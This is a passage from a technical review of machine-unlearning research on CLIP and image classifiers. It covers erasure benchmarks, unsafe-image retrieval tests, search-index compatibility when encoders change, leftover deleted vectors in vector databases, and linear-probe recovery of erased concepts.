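Over-erasure is a fault on either reading. Selvas-Sala and colleagues tested for it by applying four of the methods to the clean model, which had nothing to forget. A safe method would have left the model unchanged. Generic captions had little effect, moving the similarity from 0.142 to 0.147 and lowering ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 62.6%. Negative gradient pushed the similarity to −0.114 and direct minimisation to −0.371. These two losses don't include a check for whether the model has learned a fact, so a company using them would distort its encoder even when erasing a customer whom the model had never memorised. The test did not include CLIPErase.

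### Three ways to fail

Selvas-Sala and colleagues sort the failures into three types, and find that no method avoids all of them.

*Catastrophic damage* means that erasure removes the private facts but also much of the model's general ability. Shuffling captions lowered ImageNet accuracy by nine points. Direct minimisation lowered it by only two, but accuracy fell to 46.9% with four times as much training.

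*Over-generalised forgetting* erases related facts that should have stayed but leaves ImageNet accuracy intact. Selvas-Sala and colleagues put DELETE, CLIPErase and negative gradient in this category, and note that the worst collateral damage comes from methods that push the forget set below the clean model's similarity of 0.142. VLUnlearn stays above that level, at 0.210. However, the compromised model's similarity for other people was 0.321, so VLUnlearn removed more than half of the difference between the compromised and clean models for people it should have left alone.

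Generic captions cause *ineffective forgetting*. With them, the retrieval score was still 0.035 after the longest training, and no learning rate lowered it to the clean model's level.

The same experiments suggest that these private facts were easy to remove. Fine-tuning on retained pairs, which uses no sensitive data, lowered the retrieval score from 0.236 to 0.004 with the smallest training budget. Adding noise to the weights lowered it to 0.008. Pujol Vidal and colleagues found dogs much harder to remove. After further training without dog pictures, their model recognised dogs almost as well as before.

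The amount of data may explain the difference. Each private fact appears in roughly a dozen of SALMUBench's pictures, while the dog forget set alone contained more than half a million pairs. A method that reaches 0.001 on SALMUBench has therefore passed a fairly easy removal test, although the benchmark checks for side effects more strictly than the other papers do.

The facts may also survive in a form that the main test misses. Selvas-Sala and colleagues measured the similarity between each photo and a text containing only the person's name and the private detail. Six of the nine methods left the average similarity higher than it was in the compromised model. It could have risen for wrong details too, so this doesn't prove a leak, but auditors should still vary the wording of their queries.

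### Near-zero scores without a clean model

Yang and colleagues tested their method, CLIPErase, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. CLIP correctly labelled 86.1% of the photos in the forgotten class before the erasure and none afterwards. Its accuracy at retrieving the right class name for a photo fell from 88.6% to zero.

Nearly all the percentages reported for this class correspond to whole numbers of photos out of 158. Random guessing among 100 classes would get one or two of these right on average, and none right about one time in five. A score of zero therefore can't distinguish a model that is guessing at random from one that avoids the correct name.

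Results also vary by class. For apples, camels and porcupines, both scores were zero, but for mountains the retrieval score was 8.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mountains' complex backgrounds and the features they share with other classes. They kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation data, which seems to be the same 30% of the photos they report results on, so the scores may make erasure look somewhat more effective than it is.

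To test erasure on more natural pictures, the researchers used 120,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images, and erased the concept "woman". Accuracy on the forget set of 2,284 images fell from 96.2% to 0.74% in the main table, and to 0.33% in an appendix table. When they erased "woman", "man", "girl", "boy" and "person" together, with 42,577 pairs in the forget set, accuracy was 5.8%.

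"Woman" is an odd concept to erase by keyword, because the retain set must still contain plenty of photos of women whose captions call them a girl, a singer or a bride. The retention loss trains the model to keep matching those photos to their captions. A score near zero means the erased photos no longer match their own label. The test doesn't measure whether the model would find women under other words.

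The results on Flickr30K, a set of photos with five captions each, are closer to an ordinary search. Yang and colleagues erased one concept, which covered about 1% of the data, and then searched with full captions:

| Right item among the first ten results | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retain set, before | Retain set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption finds photo | 66.7% | 10.6% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
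| Photo finds caption | 68.3% | 8.8% | 59.2% | 46.5% |

After erasure, one caption in ten still retrieves its photo. The erasure may still have been complete, because a photo of an apple on a market stall can match its caption through the stall, just as the photo in the earlier example of the dog on a beach matched through the beach. A clean model would show how many matches to expect, but Yang and colleagues didn't have one.

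The retained photos also became harder to find, whereas on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes rose. CLIPErase did not clearly beat the simpler combination of gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set. With the simpler method, the matching photo ranked in the top ten for 7.8% of the forgotten captions and 47.1% of the retained ones.

If Selvas-Sala and colleagues had used only a forget set and a retain set, as Yang and colleagues did, CLIPErase would have scored almost perfectly on their benchmark too. The collateral damage appears only in the sensitive pairs that Selvas-Sala and colleagues held back and in the comparison with the clean model.

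### Searching for sexual and violent pictures

Poppi and colleagues tested Safe-CLIP with 1,000 real unsafe images from each of three sources: the training data of NudeNet (a nudity detector), a public list of URLs for pornographic images, and the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), from which they chose images of subjects such as harm and discrimination. They mixed each set with 10,000 random images from LAION-400M and searched it with unsafe captions from the test set of ViSU, their paired dataset. They also searched in the other direction, using the unsafe images as queries to search unsafe captions mixed with 10,000 random ones. In both directions, they counted how often the top result was unsafe.

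Yousaf and colleagues repeated this test for SafeR-CLIP and retrained Safe-CLIP for the comparison. The table shows the percentage of searches with an unsafe top result, so lower is better.

| Experiment and model | Text query: NudeNet | Text query: web list | Text query: SMID | Image query: NudeNet | Image query: web list | Image query: SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues, CLIP | 57.1 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
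| Poppi and colleagues, Safe-CLIP | 8.4 | 9.8 | 16.7 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Yousaf and colleagues, CLIP | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Yousaf and colleagues, Safe-CLIP | 43.1 | 41.1 | 26.6 | 13.0 | 21.1 | 14.2 |
| Yousaf and colleagues, SafeR-CLIP | 27.0 | 37.2 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 3.1 |

Safe-CLIP reduces unsafe results in every column of both experiments. In Poppi and colleagues' gallery, 1,000 of the 11,000 pictures are unsafe, so picking at random would return an unsafe one 9% of the time. Safe-CLIP's rates for sexual pictures, 8.4% and 9.8%, are close to that.

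The gains are smaller for SMID, where unsafe results fell by 31.1 points for text queries and 6.9 for image queries. Poppi and colleagues write that the drops were more than 45 and 30 points in all three settings, but their own SMID figures contradict this. Safe-CLIP's training data covers violence, theft and cruelty as well as sex, but these take many visual forms, and the unsafe training pictures were all synthetic.

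Figures from the two papers should not be compared. Unaltered CLIP returns unsafe results for 41% to 66% of queries in one experiment and 92% to 100% in the other, although the descriptions of the test are nearly the same. Safe-CLIP blocks text queries better than image queries in Poppi and colleagues' results, but worse in those of Yousaf and colleagues. Something in the galleries or the training must differ, and until the cause is known, neither paper is enough to establish which kind of query is safer. Yousaf and colleagues' comparison is fair within their own experiment, where SafeR-CLIP beats Safe-CLIP in all six columns. SafeR-CLIP still ranks an unsafe picture first for more than a third of text queries on the web list.

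Both papers count only the top result for these real pictures, so an unsafe picture in second place would not affect the score, even though a search engine shows a page of results.

Poppi and colleagues also tested a CLIP-style model trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset whose makers had filtered out unsafe pictures. The model still returned unsafe pictures for 50% to 64% of text queries. Filters miss some unsafe pictures in a dataset that large, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on none would behave. But it does suggest that retraining on filtered data would not have stopped unsafe retrievals either.

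### Finding the harmless twin

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP aim to replace an unsafe result with a similar safe one, and both papers measure how often this works. For example, a search with an unsafe caption succeeds if the top result from a gallery of safe and unsafe pictures is the safe picture paired with that caption. In Poppi and colleagues' test on ViSU, Safe-CLIP raised the success rate from 2.0% to 8.0% for text queries and from 4.5% to 19.1% for image queries.

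These rates are low partly because many of ViSU's safe and unsafe captions match poorly, as with the gun and the bundt cake.

Yousaf and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test set, NSFW-Caps. They took captioned photos from NoCaps, which shows many objects that are rare in COCO, and used the language model Llama 3 to add an unsafe detail to each caption while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, it added a handgun beside a vase of white flowers on a table. They generated an image from each new caption, used two detectors to remove images that weren't visibly unsafe, and kept the caption pairs with the highest text-similarity scores. This left 1,000 sets, each with a safe photo, a safe caption, an unsafe image and an unsafe caption. The average similarity between safe and unsafe captions is 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

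| Safe partner is the top result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU, unsafe caption as query | 2.8% | 14.5% | 27.9% |
| ViSU, unsafe picture as query | 5.5% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| NSFW-Caps, unsafe caption as query | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| NSFW-Caps, unsafe picture as query | 7.9% | 47.1% | 72.3% |

When the query is the safe caption, SafeR-CLIP finds the right photo 81.8% of the time. Mentioning a handgun in the caption therefore hardly changes what the search returns.

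Most of the improvement for unsafe captions on ViSU came from SafeR-CLIP's new loss, which pushes each unsafe item away from its old partner in the other modality. Adding this loss to Safe-CLIP raised the success rate from 14.5% to 28.0%. Yousaf and colleagues emphasise a second change, choosing the nearest safe caption as the target, but adding it barely changed the rate (27.9%). It raised the rate for unsafe pictures as queries from 22.1% to 25.0%, and also improved general zero-shot accuracy.

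The 79.5% is hard to interpret. If SafeR-CLIP had made the picture with the handgun indistinguishable from the photo without it, the two would tie, and the safe one would come first about half the time at most. It comes first far more often, so the image encoder must still treat the two pictures differently. The encoder may still detect the handgun, or it may distinguish photographs from generated images. In ViSU and NSFW-Caps, every safe picture is a photograph and every unsafe one is generated, so an encoder could do well on both datasets by learning to prefer photographs.

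The test with real unsafe pictures rules out this shortcut, and SafeR-CLIP's results there are more modest. But that test also uses different queries and a different gallery, so the gap between the two results doesn't show how much the shortcut matters. Testing on a version of NSFW-Caps with generated safe pictures would show this.

Every unsafe caption in NSFW-Caps also includes harmless details, such as the vase and the table, that can lead the search to a safe photo. A query that consists only of the word "handgun" has no such details.

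### One dataset, and one kind of search

Erasure that works on one image collection may not work on another. After the subgroup erasure by Zhang and colleagues, searches no longer found airplanes in CIFAR-10 but could still find them in ImageNet. This fits their aim, which was to forget some airplanes and keep others. A company that wanted to remove all airplanes and checked only CIFAR-10 would have wrongly concluded that the erasure had succeeded.

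The benchmark and the tests of Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and CLIPErase all match text with images, in one direction or both. None of the tests uses a photo as the query to find other photos. This matters because, as the projection example showed, an erasure can break the link between photos and text but leave photos of the same thing close together.

SALMUBench would suit such a test because it has dozens of pictures of each person. An erased encoder might still place those pictures close together, and a company might store each one with its original caption. In that case, a new photo of a person could not directly retrieve the caption containing their phone number, but it could retrieve an old photo of them that is stored with that caption.

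## Studies of search indexes when the encoder changes

The retrieval tests on CLIP all used rebuilt indexes, so they don't show what a search engine returns while some or all of the old vectors are still in place. The same question arises when a company upgrades its encoder, and several groups have measured what happens. Their encoders handle faces, landmarks and everyday objects, and the new encoder should recognise more than the old one, whereas an erased encoder should recognise less. These experiments don't erase a concept, so they are only indirect evidence about erasure. A study of deleted vectors is also only indirect evidence, although it includes vectors from CLIP.

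### New queries against old vectors

Shen and colleagues trained two face-recognition encoders, an old one on half the people in a set of 59,000 celebrities and a new one on all of them. They tested both on a separate collection of about 130,000 images. The table shows how often a search found the right person, at a setting that allowed false matches in 1% of searches.

| Encoder for the queries | Old index | Index rebuilt with the same encoder |
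|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 59.3% | does not apply |
| New encoder, trained independently | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| New encoder, with a penalty for distance from the old vectors | 0.5% | not reported |
| New encoder, backward-compatible training | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| The same, with stand-ins for the added people | 70.7% | 74.4% |

The independent encoder performs best of the five once the index is rebuilt, but it is useless with the old index. Two networks trained separately need not use the same directions for the same features. Rotating every vector of one encoder would leave its own searches unchanged but ruin any comparison with another encoder's vectors. Bui, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 in *Learning Along the Arrow of Time*. The top result was right for 57.2% of queries with the old encoder, 1.9% when the new encoder's queries were run against the old index,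 and 71.6% after the index was rebuilt.

A concept can seem to be erased when the encoder changes, then return after re-indexing. For example, a company might change its encoder, search the old index for dogs and find none. The cause may be a mismatch between the new encoder's query vectors and the old vectors in the index, which re-indexing would fix. Searching for cats as well would help distinguish a mismatch from erasure. If that search also finds none, the failed search for dogs isn't evidence of erasure.

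An erased CLIP should be less affected by this mismatch, since erasure starts from the original weights. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval*, observe that old and new encoders agree more when both start from the same pretrained weights, though how much they agree varies. In Shen and colleagues' pedestrian-recognition test, combining two encoders trained without any matching lowered the search score from 42.9 to 26.7, a far smaller drop than the collapse with faces.

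Backward-compatible training, their remedy, uses the classifier at the end of the old network, which assigns each vector to one of the people in the training data. They freeze this classifier and add a second term to the new encoder's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{old classifier}}$$

The second term increases when the old classifier fails to recognise people from the new vectors, so the new encoder has to put each face roughly where the old one did. The old classifier has no entry for people added later, so one version uses the average of each person's old vectors instead. In CLIP, text embeddings serve as the classifier. A direct adaptation would therefore train the new image encoder to match photos with the old text embeddings, including the one for "dog" unless someone left it out.

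### A partly rebuilt index

Re-encoding billions of pictures can take weeks or months, according to Zhang and colleagues. They study what they call a hot refresh, in which the new encoder handles queries from the first day and the stored vectors change gradually. Their main test has 761,757 landmark photos and 750 queries. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when the right photos come near the top. The old system scored 9.9. With compatible training, the new encoder's score rose steadily:

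| Share of the index re-encoded | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.1 |

The average score can hide queries that worked before the upgrade but fail partway through it. A mixed index compares the query with old vectors for some photos and new vectors for others, and the two kinds of score may be on different scales. If the right photo still has its old vector, a wrong photo with a new vector may rank above it. With a lower temperature in the loss, enough queries failed this way to lower the overall score from 10.3 to 10.1 after the first 20% of the rebuild, although it later reached 15.9.

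For an erased concept, the curve could look quite different. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100,000 dog photos in its index and an edited image encoder. Re-encoded dog photos score 0 with the word "dog", while the old vectors still score 0.30. If the company re-encodes its photos in random order, about 1,000 dog photos still have their old vectors when 99% of the index is new. The first page of ten results stays full of dogs until fewer than ten of those vectors remain. A landmark query has a limited set of right answers, so each re-encoded photo can affect its score, but any dog photo is a right answer for "dog".

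A mixed index can also fail in the opposite direction. If rescaling raises a photo's score, as it did for the dog on the beach, the photo will rank higher in the results as soon as the company re-encodes it.

The order in which photos are re-encoded therefore matters. *FastFill* (Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network that converts old vectors into the new encoder's space and estimates each converted vector's error. The company then re-encodes the photos with the largest expected errors first. On ImageNet, this order gave an average score of 44.8 over the whole rebuild, compared with 42.1 for a random order with the same kind of converter.

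Their test on faces is closer to the problem of erasure, because it follows one group of pictures through the rebuild. They trained an old encoder on 500 men and 50 women, and it recognised men 90.6% of the time and women 68.7%. A new encoder, trained on equal numbers, reduced the gap from 21.9 points to 1.2. Converting the old vectors narrowed the gap to 9.4 points before any photos were re-encoded. After 25% of the photos were re-encoded in the chosen order, the gap was as small as with the new encoder, because women's photos came first. An earlier method that used a random order needed a complete rebuild to reduce the gap that far.

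A company could apply the same idea to dogs by ranking its stored vectors by their similarity to the original text embedding of "dog" and re-encoding the most similar first. Most dog photos would then drop out of text search results early in the rebuild. Photos in which the original CLIP had missed the dog would be re-encoded late, but searches for "dog" would rarely have found them.

Converting vectors also works without the original pictures, which Zhang and colleagues note a company may have had to delete for privacy reasons. The conversion is exact when the erasure is a projection, but for a trained erasure the converter would have to learn from examples what the erased encoder does to a dog photo. Jaeckle and colleagues acknowledge that conversion is never perfect on new pictures, and the remaining error might well include traces of the dog, which their accuracy tests weren't designed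 to detect.

### Matching old vectors while forgetting what they encode

For searches by photo, backward compatibility requires the opposite of erasure. Under the strict definition from Shen and colleagues, for any two photos of the same class, the new vector of one must be at least as close to the old vector of the other as their old vectors were to each other. For example, a dog photo encoded by the new model must match the stored dog photos at least as well as it did before. These papers are about accuracy and do not report a conflict with erasure, which is an inference from the definition.

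These studies document a similar conflict between matching the old index and improving quality. Bui and colleagues object that the usual methods force a new encoder to reproduce outdated vectors, even poor ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by varying the weight of the matching loss. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 improved the score on the old index from 10.7 to 11.2, but lowered the score on the fully rebuilt index from 15.6 to 14.3. A matching loss strong enough to preserve the old encoder's mistakes would presumably also preserve its knowledge of a concept meant to be erased, such as dogs.

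The conflict is milder for text searches. When a projection removes a dog photo's similarity of 0.30 to the dog text, the photo's new vector still has a similarity of 0.95 to its old one. But a new dog photo would also stay close to the old vectors of other dog photos, so the closer the new vectors are to the old ones, the less the erasure affects image-to-image search.

One compromise is to match the old vectors only for photos without dogs. Safe-CLIP and CLIPErase already do something like this with a loss that keeps retained items near their original embeddings, though CLIPErase's loss is weak. Searches for cats could then keep working on the old index. The index would still contain the old dog vectors, which the company would have to re-encode or delete.

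Bui and colleagues loosen the pull differently, according to how certain the old encoder was about each picture. They place the vectors in hyperbolic space, where distance from the centre indicates this certainty, and give the new encoder more freedom where the old one was uncertain. In one CIFAR-100 test, accuracy was 71.6% on the old index, only 0.5 points below the 72.1% after a rebuild. This weighting would probably work against erasure. The original CLIP recognises dogs well, so the pull towards its old vectors would be strong for the pictures that the new encoder should treat differently.

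Compatibility can also pass from one generation of encoders to the next. Shen and colleagues trained a second encoder to match the first and a third to match only the second. The third still searched the first encoder's index with 36.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the first encoder on its own index. If a company erased dogs from one encoder, kept the old index and later trained a successor to match that index, it could unintentionally bring the concept back. None of these experiments tested this, but it follows from the loss, which trains the successor to match the old index.

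In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (October 2026) store a classifier's scores for its classes instead of its internal features, and don't train the new encoder against the old one. Two classifiers trained separately on the same classes both have an entry for "dog", so their vectors are comparable from the start. When the new classifier has more classes than the old one, a fixed formula discards the extra entries and realigns the rest.

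This removes the pull towards old vectors, but it doesn't solve erasure. The formula covers classes that a new classifier adds but not those it drops. Even if a company deleted the "dog" entry from every stored vector, dog photos would probably still stand out by their high scores for "wolf" and "fox". The method also needs a fixed list of classes, which CLIP doesn't have.

### Vectors that survive deletion

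The old vectors may remain on disk even after a rebuild. Many vector databases store vectors in a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query. Removing a vector would break some of the paths, so databases often mark it as deleted and hide it from the results instead.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 text vectors in each of three systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, all 500 were still in the index file, practically unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function, so all 5,000 remained. Weaviate's file format prevented a direct check, but its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there.

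They also stored CLIP vectors of 4,324 face photos of 158 people in ChromaDB. After they deleted 158 of these vectors, the leftover data still identified the right person in 99.2% of cases, compared with 0.63% for guessing. The identification relied on other photos of the same people that were still in the database, so it does not show that a person could be identified from a deleted face alone. In tests on text, they recovered 25.5% of the names in 98 short biographies, but almost nothing from real hospital notes until they adapted their tools to medical language.

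Deleted vectors can affect ordinary searches too, because the search still passes through them to reach other results. In a small FAISS test, 95% of the result lists differed between an index with hidden vectors and one without them. That figure probably overstates the everyday effect, since the test queries were all very close to the deleted vectors.

Leftover vectors can expose an erased concept because they come from the original encoder. Anyone who obtains the old file can search it with the original CLIP and find the dogs, however thoroughly the new encoder erased them. Re-indexing might also produce such leftovers. If a database replaces a vector by marking the old one as deleted and adding a new one, a complete rebuild in place would leave a full set of old dog vectors behind. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested deletions but not replacements, so this is a possibility to check for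 each system.

Building a new index from scratch and destroying the old file avoids the problem, except that earlier backups still contain the old vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's vectors when that user asks for deletion, then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and reduced recovery to zero. But the encrypted vectors stay in the graph, and the share of correct neighbours among the first ten results fell to 90.4%. The key must also be destroyed completely, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it on disk.

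The comparison with rebuilding is somewhat unfair. It treats a rebuild as ineffective because an attacker may have copied the index beforehand. But if the company encrypts the vectors only at the time of deletion, an earlier copy contains readable vectors too. Encryption would protect backups only if the company had encrypted the vectors from the start, and then it would need a way to search the encrypted vectors.

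### Removing pictures from a public dataset

LAION-5B is an example of the reverse situation, in which the collection changes but the encoders don't. The non-profit LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024.

The dataset consists of web links and captions, so cleaning it means removing entries from a list. That protects people who download the new list, but it does not change the weights of a CLIP model trained on the old one. The model still gives every picture the same vector as before, so re-indexing a collection with it changes nothing. To benefit from the cleaning, a developer would have to train a new encoder or erase the concept from the existing one.

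### What each state of an index means for an erased concept

| State of the index | What the studies measured | What this suggests for an erased concept |
|---|---|---|
| Old: new queries, no stored photo re-encoded | Accuracy from 0.0% to 70.7% in face search, depending on how Shen and colleagues trained the new encoder | A failed search may only reflect mismatched vectors, in which case the concept can return with the rebuild. |
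| Mixed: some photos re-encoded | A gradual rise in the landmark search of Zhang and colleagues, with occasional setbacks | By inference, the concept can fill the first page until the rebuild is almost complete, unless its photos come first. |
| Rebuilt: all photos re-encoded | In the CLIP tests described earlier, much weaker matches between text and images, to a degree that varied by method and dataset | Direct evidence exists for searches between text and images, but those tests did not cover searches from photo to photo. |
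| Deleted but not purged | All deleted vectors still present in ChromaDB and FAISS, and probably in Weaviate, in the tests of Chakraborttii and colleagues | Anyone with the old file and the original encoder can still find the concept. |

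## What can still be read from an erased encoder: probes of frozen embeddings

Whether a search by photo would still find dogs after they are erased from an encoder depends on where the encoder places dog images in its embedding space. Researchers usually test this by training a linear probe on the frozen embeddings. Pujol Vidal and colleagues did this for CLIP and for MERU, its hyperbolic relative, after erasing dogs from both. Three other groups ran similar tests in 2026 on ordinary image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes and no text encoder.

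### Dogs in an erased CLIP

The table shows the percentage of photos labelled correctly. "Before" and "after" are zero-shot results, and the probe results were also measured after erasure. The Pets dataset covers 37 breeds of dog and cat, so a correct answer names the breed. STL-10 has much the same classes as CIFAR-10 but larger photos, and the paper reports no STL-10 results for the original models.

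| Photos | CLIP before | CLIP after | CLIP probe | MERU before | MERU after | MERU probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dogs | 66.4 | 21.2 | 85.2 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, other classes | 59.4 | 58.7 | 89.9 | 38.1 | 54.0 | 89.3 |
| Pets, dog breeds | 73.2 | 31.5 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 10.8 | 86.7 |
| Pets, cat breeds | 74.6 | 74.9 | 86.1 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 84.8 |
| STL-10, dogs | – | 83.1 | 92.4 | – | 38.0 | 93.6 |
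| STL-10, other classes | – | 88.1 | 95.1 | – | 84.3 | 94.9 |

Erasure is far more thorough in MERU than in CLIP when measured by zero-shot accuracy, but probe results for the two models are almost identical. The erasure from CLIP was also less complete than it appears on CIFAR-10, since the erased model still labelled 83.1% of the dogs in STL-10 correctly in zero-shot classification.

In CLIP, erasure reduced accuracy on the retained classes only slightly. In MERU, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10's non-dog classes and 8.9 points on cat breeds, compared with a MERU model that Pujol Vidal and colleagues trained further on all the data, including dogs. That model is a fairer baseline than the original MERU, which labelled many horses as dogs and had only 38.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10's non-dog classes.

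The jump from 21.2% to 85.2% overstates how much a probe recovers. For the unerased CIFAR-10 classes, the probe raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.7% to 89.9%, so training on labelled photos adds about 31 points by itself. Comparing dogs with the other classes under the same probe is more informative. Dogs scored 4.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points lower on STL-10, while dog breeds scored 1.4 points higher than cat breeds. The embeddings therefore still separate a beagle from a pug, which takes more detail than recognising a dog.

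Pujol Vidal and colleagues explain that their method changes the link between images and text but not the structure of the image features. Their two-dimensional plots of the embeddings are consistent with this. Photos of dogs, cats, pizzas and buses still form separate clusters after erasure, although images and texts have moved further apart. They caution that such plots distort distances.

### Food and flowers as a control

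The study used one random seed. It also did not probe the original models, so it doesn't show directly how much the erasure lowered the probe's score for dogs. A larger experiment in the same paper, in which Pujol Vidal and colleagues erased dogs, cats, food and plants together, partly makes up for this. Food and plants were in the retain set when only dogs were erased, so the probe's scores on the dogs-only models serve as a baseline for those two classes.

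In CLIP, zero-shot accuracy on flower photos was 44.7% with only dogs erased and 19.2% with plants erased too. A linear probe scored 95.4% on the same photos in both cases. On food, its accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.3%. In MERU, the probe's accuracy dropped slightly more, from 93.8% to 92.6% on flowers and from 83.8% to 83.0% on food. Erasing a concept with this method therefore removed almost none of the information that a linear classifier needs.

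The same experiment can't settle the question for dogs on CIFAR-10, because the paper reports identical figures for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 whenever the erasure covers more than dogs. This is probably a copying error.

### How a model can lose the label and keep the features

Image classifiers show the same pattern, and retraining them takes little enough compute that researchers can include a control. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed a single class from a small network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, repeated this for each of the ten classes, and averaged the results. Besides a linear probe, they used nearest class centre, a test that averages the features of each class and assigns each photo to the class with the closest average.

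The methods they tested include:

- "Random labels" trains on the forget set with random wrong labels.
- SalUn does the same but changes only the weights with the largest gradients.
- UNSIR trains on noise patterns that maximise the error for the class, then repairs the model on retained photos.
- SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and to match it elsewhere.
- NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest.
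- SVD, which needs no training, suppresses the directions in the features that single out the class.

The table shows accuracy on test photos of the forgotten class.

| Model | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
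| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that a simple probe can recover nearly the original accuracy. This is true for random labels and SalUn, but SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score below the retrained model. With the retrained model as the clean reference, the probe results for these three methods do not indicate that erasure failed.

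The classifier's last layer explains this. It has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector best matches the photo's features. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and each weight vector lines up with the average of its class. Researchers call this neural collapse. With three classes, such as dogs, cats and horses, the averages would lie 120 degrees apart, so any two averages of length one would have a dot product of −0.5.

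Gao and colleagues prove that if the features stay fixed while NegGrad, applied to dogs, changes the last layer, the dog weights come to point away from the dog average, and the other weight vectors each gain a share of it. Suppose the dog weights become −0.5 times the dog average, and the cat weights become 0.8 times the cat average plus 0.3 times the dog average. A typical dog photo then scores −0.5 for "dog" and −0.1 for "cat", so the model no longer labels it a dog, even though the photo's features have not changed.

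Experiments confirm that changing only the last layer is enough to make a classifier fail on a forgotten class. Gao and colleagues restricted seven methods, including ordinary training on the retained classes, to changing that layer. With all seven, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was at most 0.01%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93%. In CLIP, moving the text embedding of "dog" can have the same effect on zero-shot classification.

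Choosing the weights more carefully doesn't change this. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, replaced SalUn's selection with a random one of the same size, and in another test trained every weight. The forgotten class was equally recoverable in all three cases. Before any selection, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the last layers, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network. Selecting weights by Fisher information, the measure behind Selective Synaptic Dampening, gave nearly the same selection as SalUn. When they froze the last layers so that only earlier ones could change, the model could still forget the class in its output, but the class remained linearly separable.

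### Two retrained controls that disagree

Gao and colleagues tested a model retrained without any photos of the forgotten class, and a probe on its features still labeled 77.4% of photos from that class correctly. They attribute this to features that transfer from the other classes. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran what seems to be the same test but got 45.1%, and concluded that the class is no longer linearly separable after retraining.

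| | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
| Forgotten class | Each of the ten in turn | Apparently airplanes |
| Photos scored | Test photos | The forget set, on which the probe also trained |
| Probe training | Not reported | 10 epochs, learning rate 0.001 |
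| Retrained model: probe on the forgotten class | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| Retrained model: own output on the other classes | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Retrained model: probe on the other classes | 90.5% | 98.3% |

Yong and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from their number, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The 32-point gap between the two controls is still unexplained, and most of the differences in the table would predict a gap in the opposite direction. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 should raise the probe's score by giving the network more general features, and scoring a probe on photos it has trained on should raise it too. The choice of class is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the standard deviation across the ten classes in the study by Gao and colleagues was only 4.6 points.

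That leaves the probe's training as the most likely cause. In a retrained network, the retained classes differ strongly along a few directions, and a new linear layer learns those first. The differences that separate the forgotten class are weaker, so a short training run at a low learning rate may end before the layer learns them. The scores on the other classes fit this explanation. In the study by Yong and colleagues, adding the forgotten class lowered those scores by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the probe seldom chose the new label. In the study by Gao and colleagues, it lowered them by 4.2 points. Neither group tried both ways of training a probe on the same network, which would show whether this explanation is right.

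The control's score also depends on what else the network has learned. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues found that a probe recovered a single missing class better from the retrained network (85.2%) than from the original (75.0%). CIFAR-100's classes come in groups of five related ones, so the retrained network had probably learned from the other classes in the group. When they left out two whole groups at once, ten classes in all, the retrained network scored only 60.9%, against 75.9% for the original. Habbati and colleagues, using a test based on typical examples of each class, likewise found that SalUn scored about 52 points above its retrained control on CIFAR-10 but close to it on CIFAR-100.

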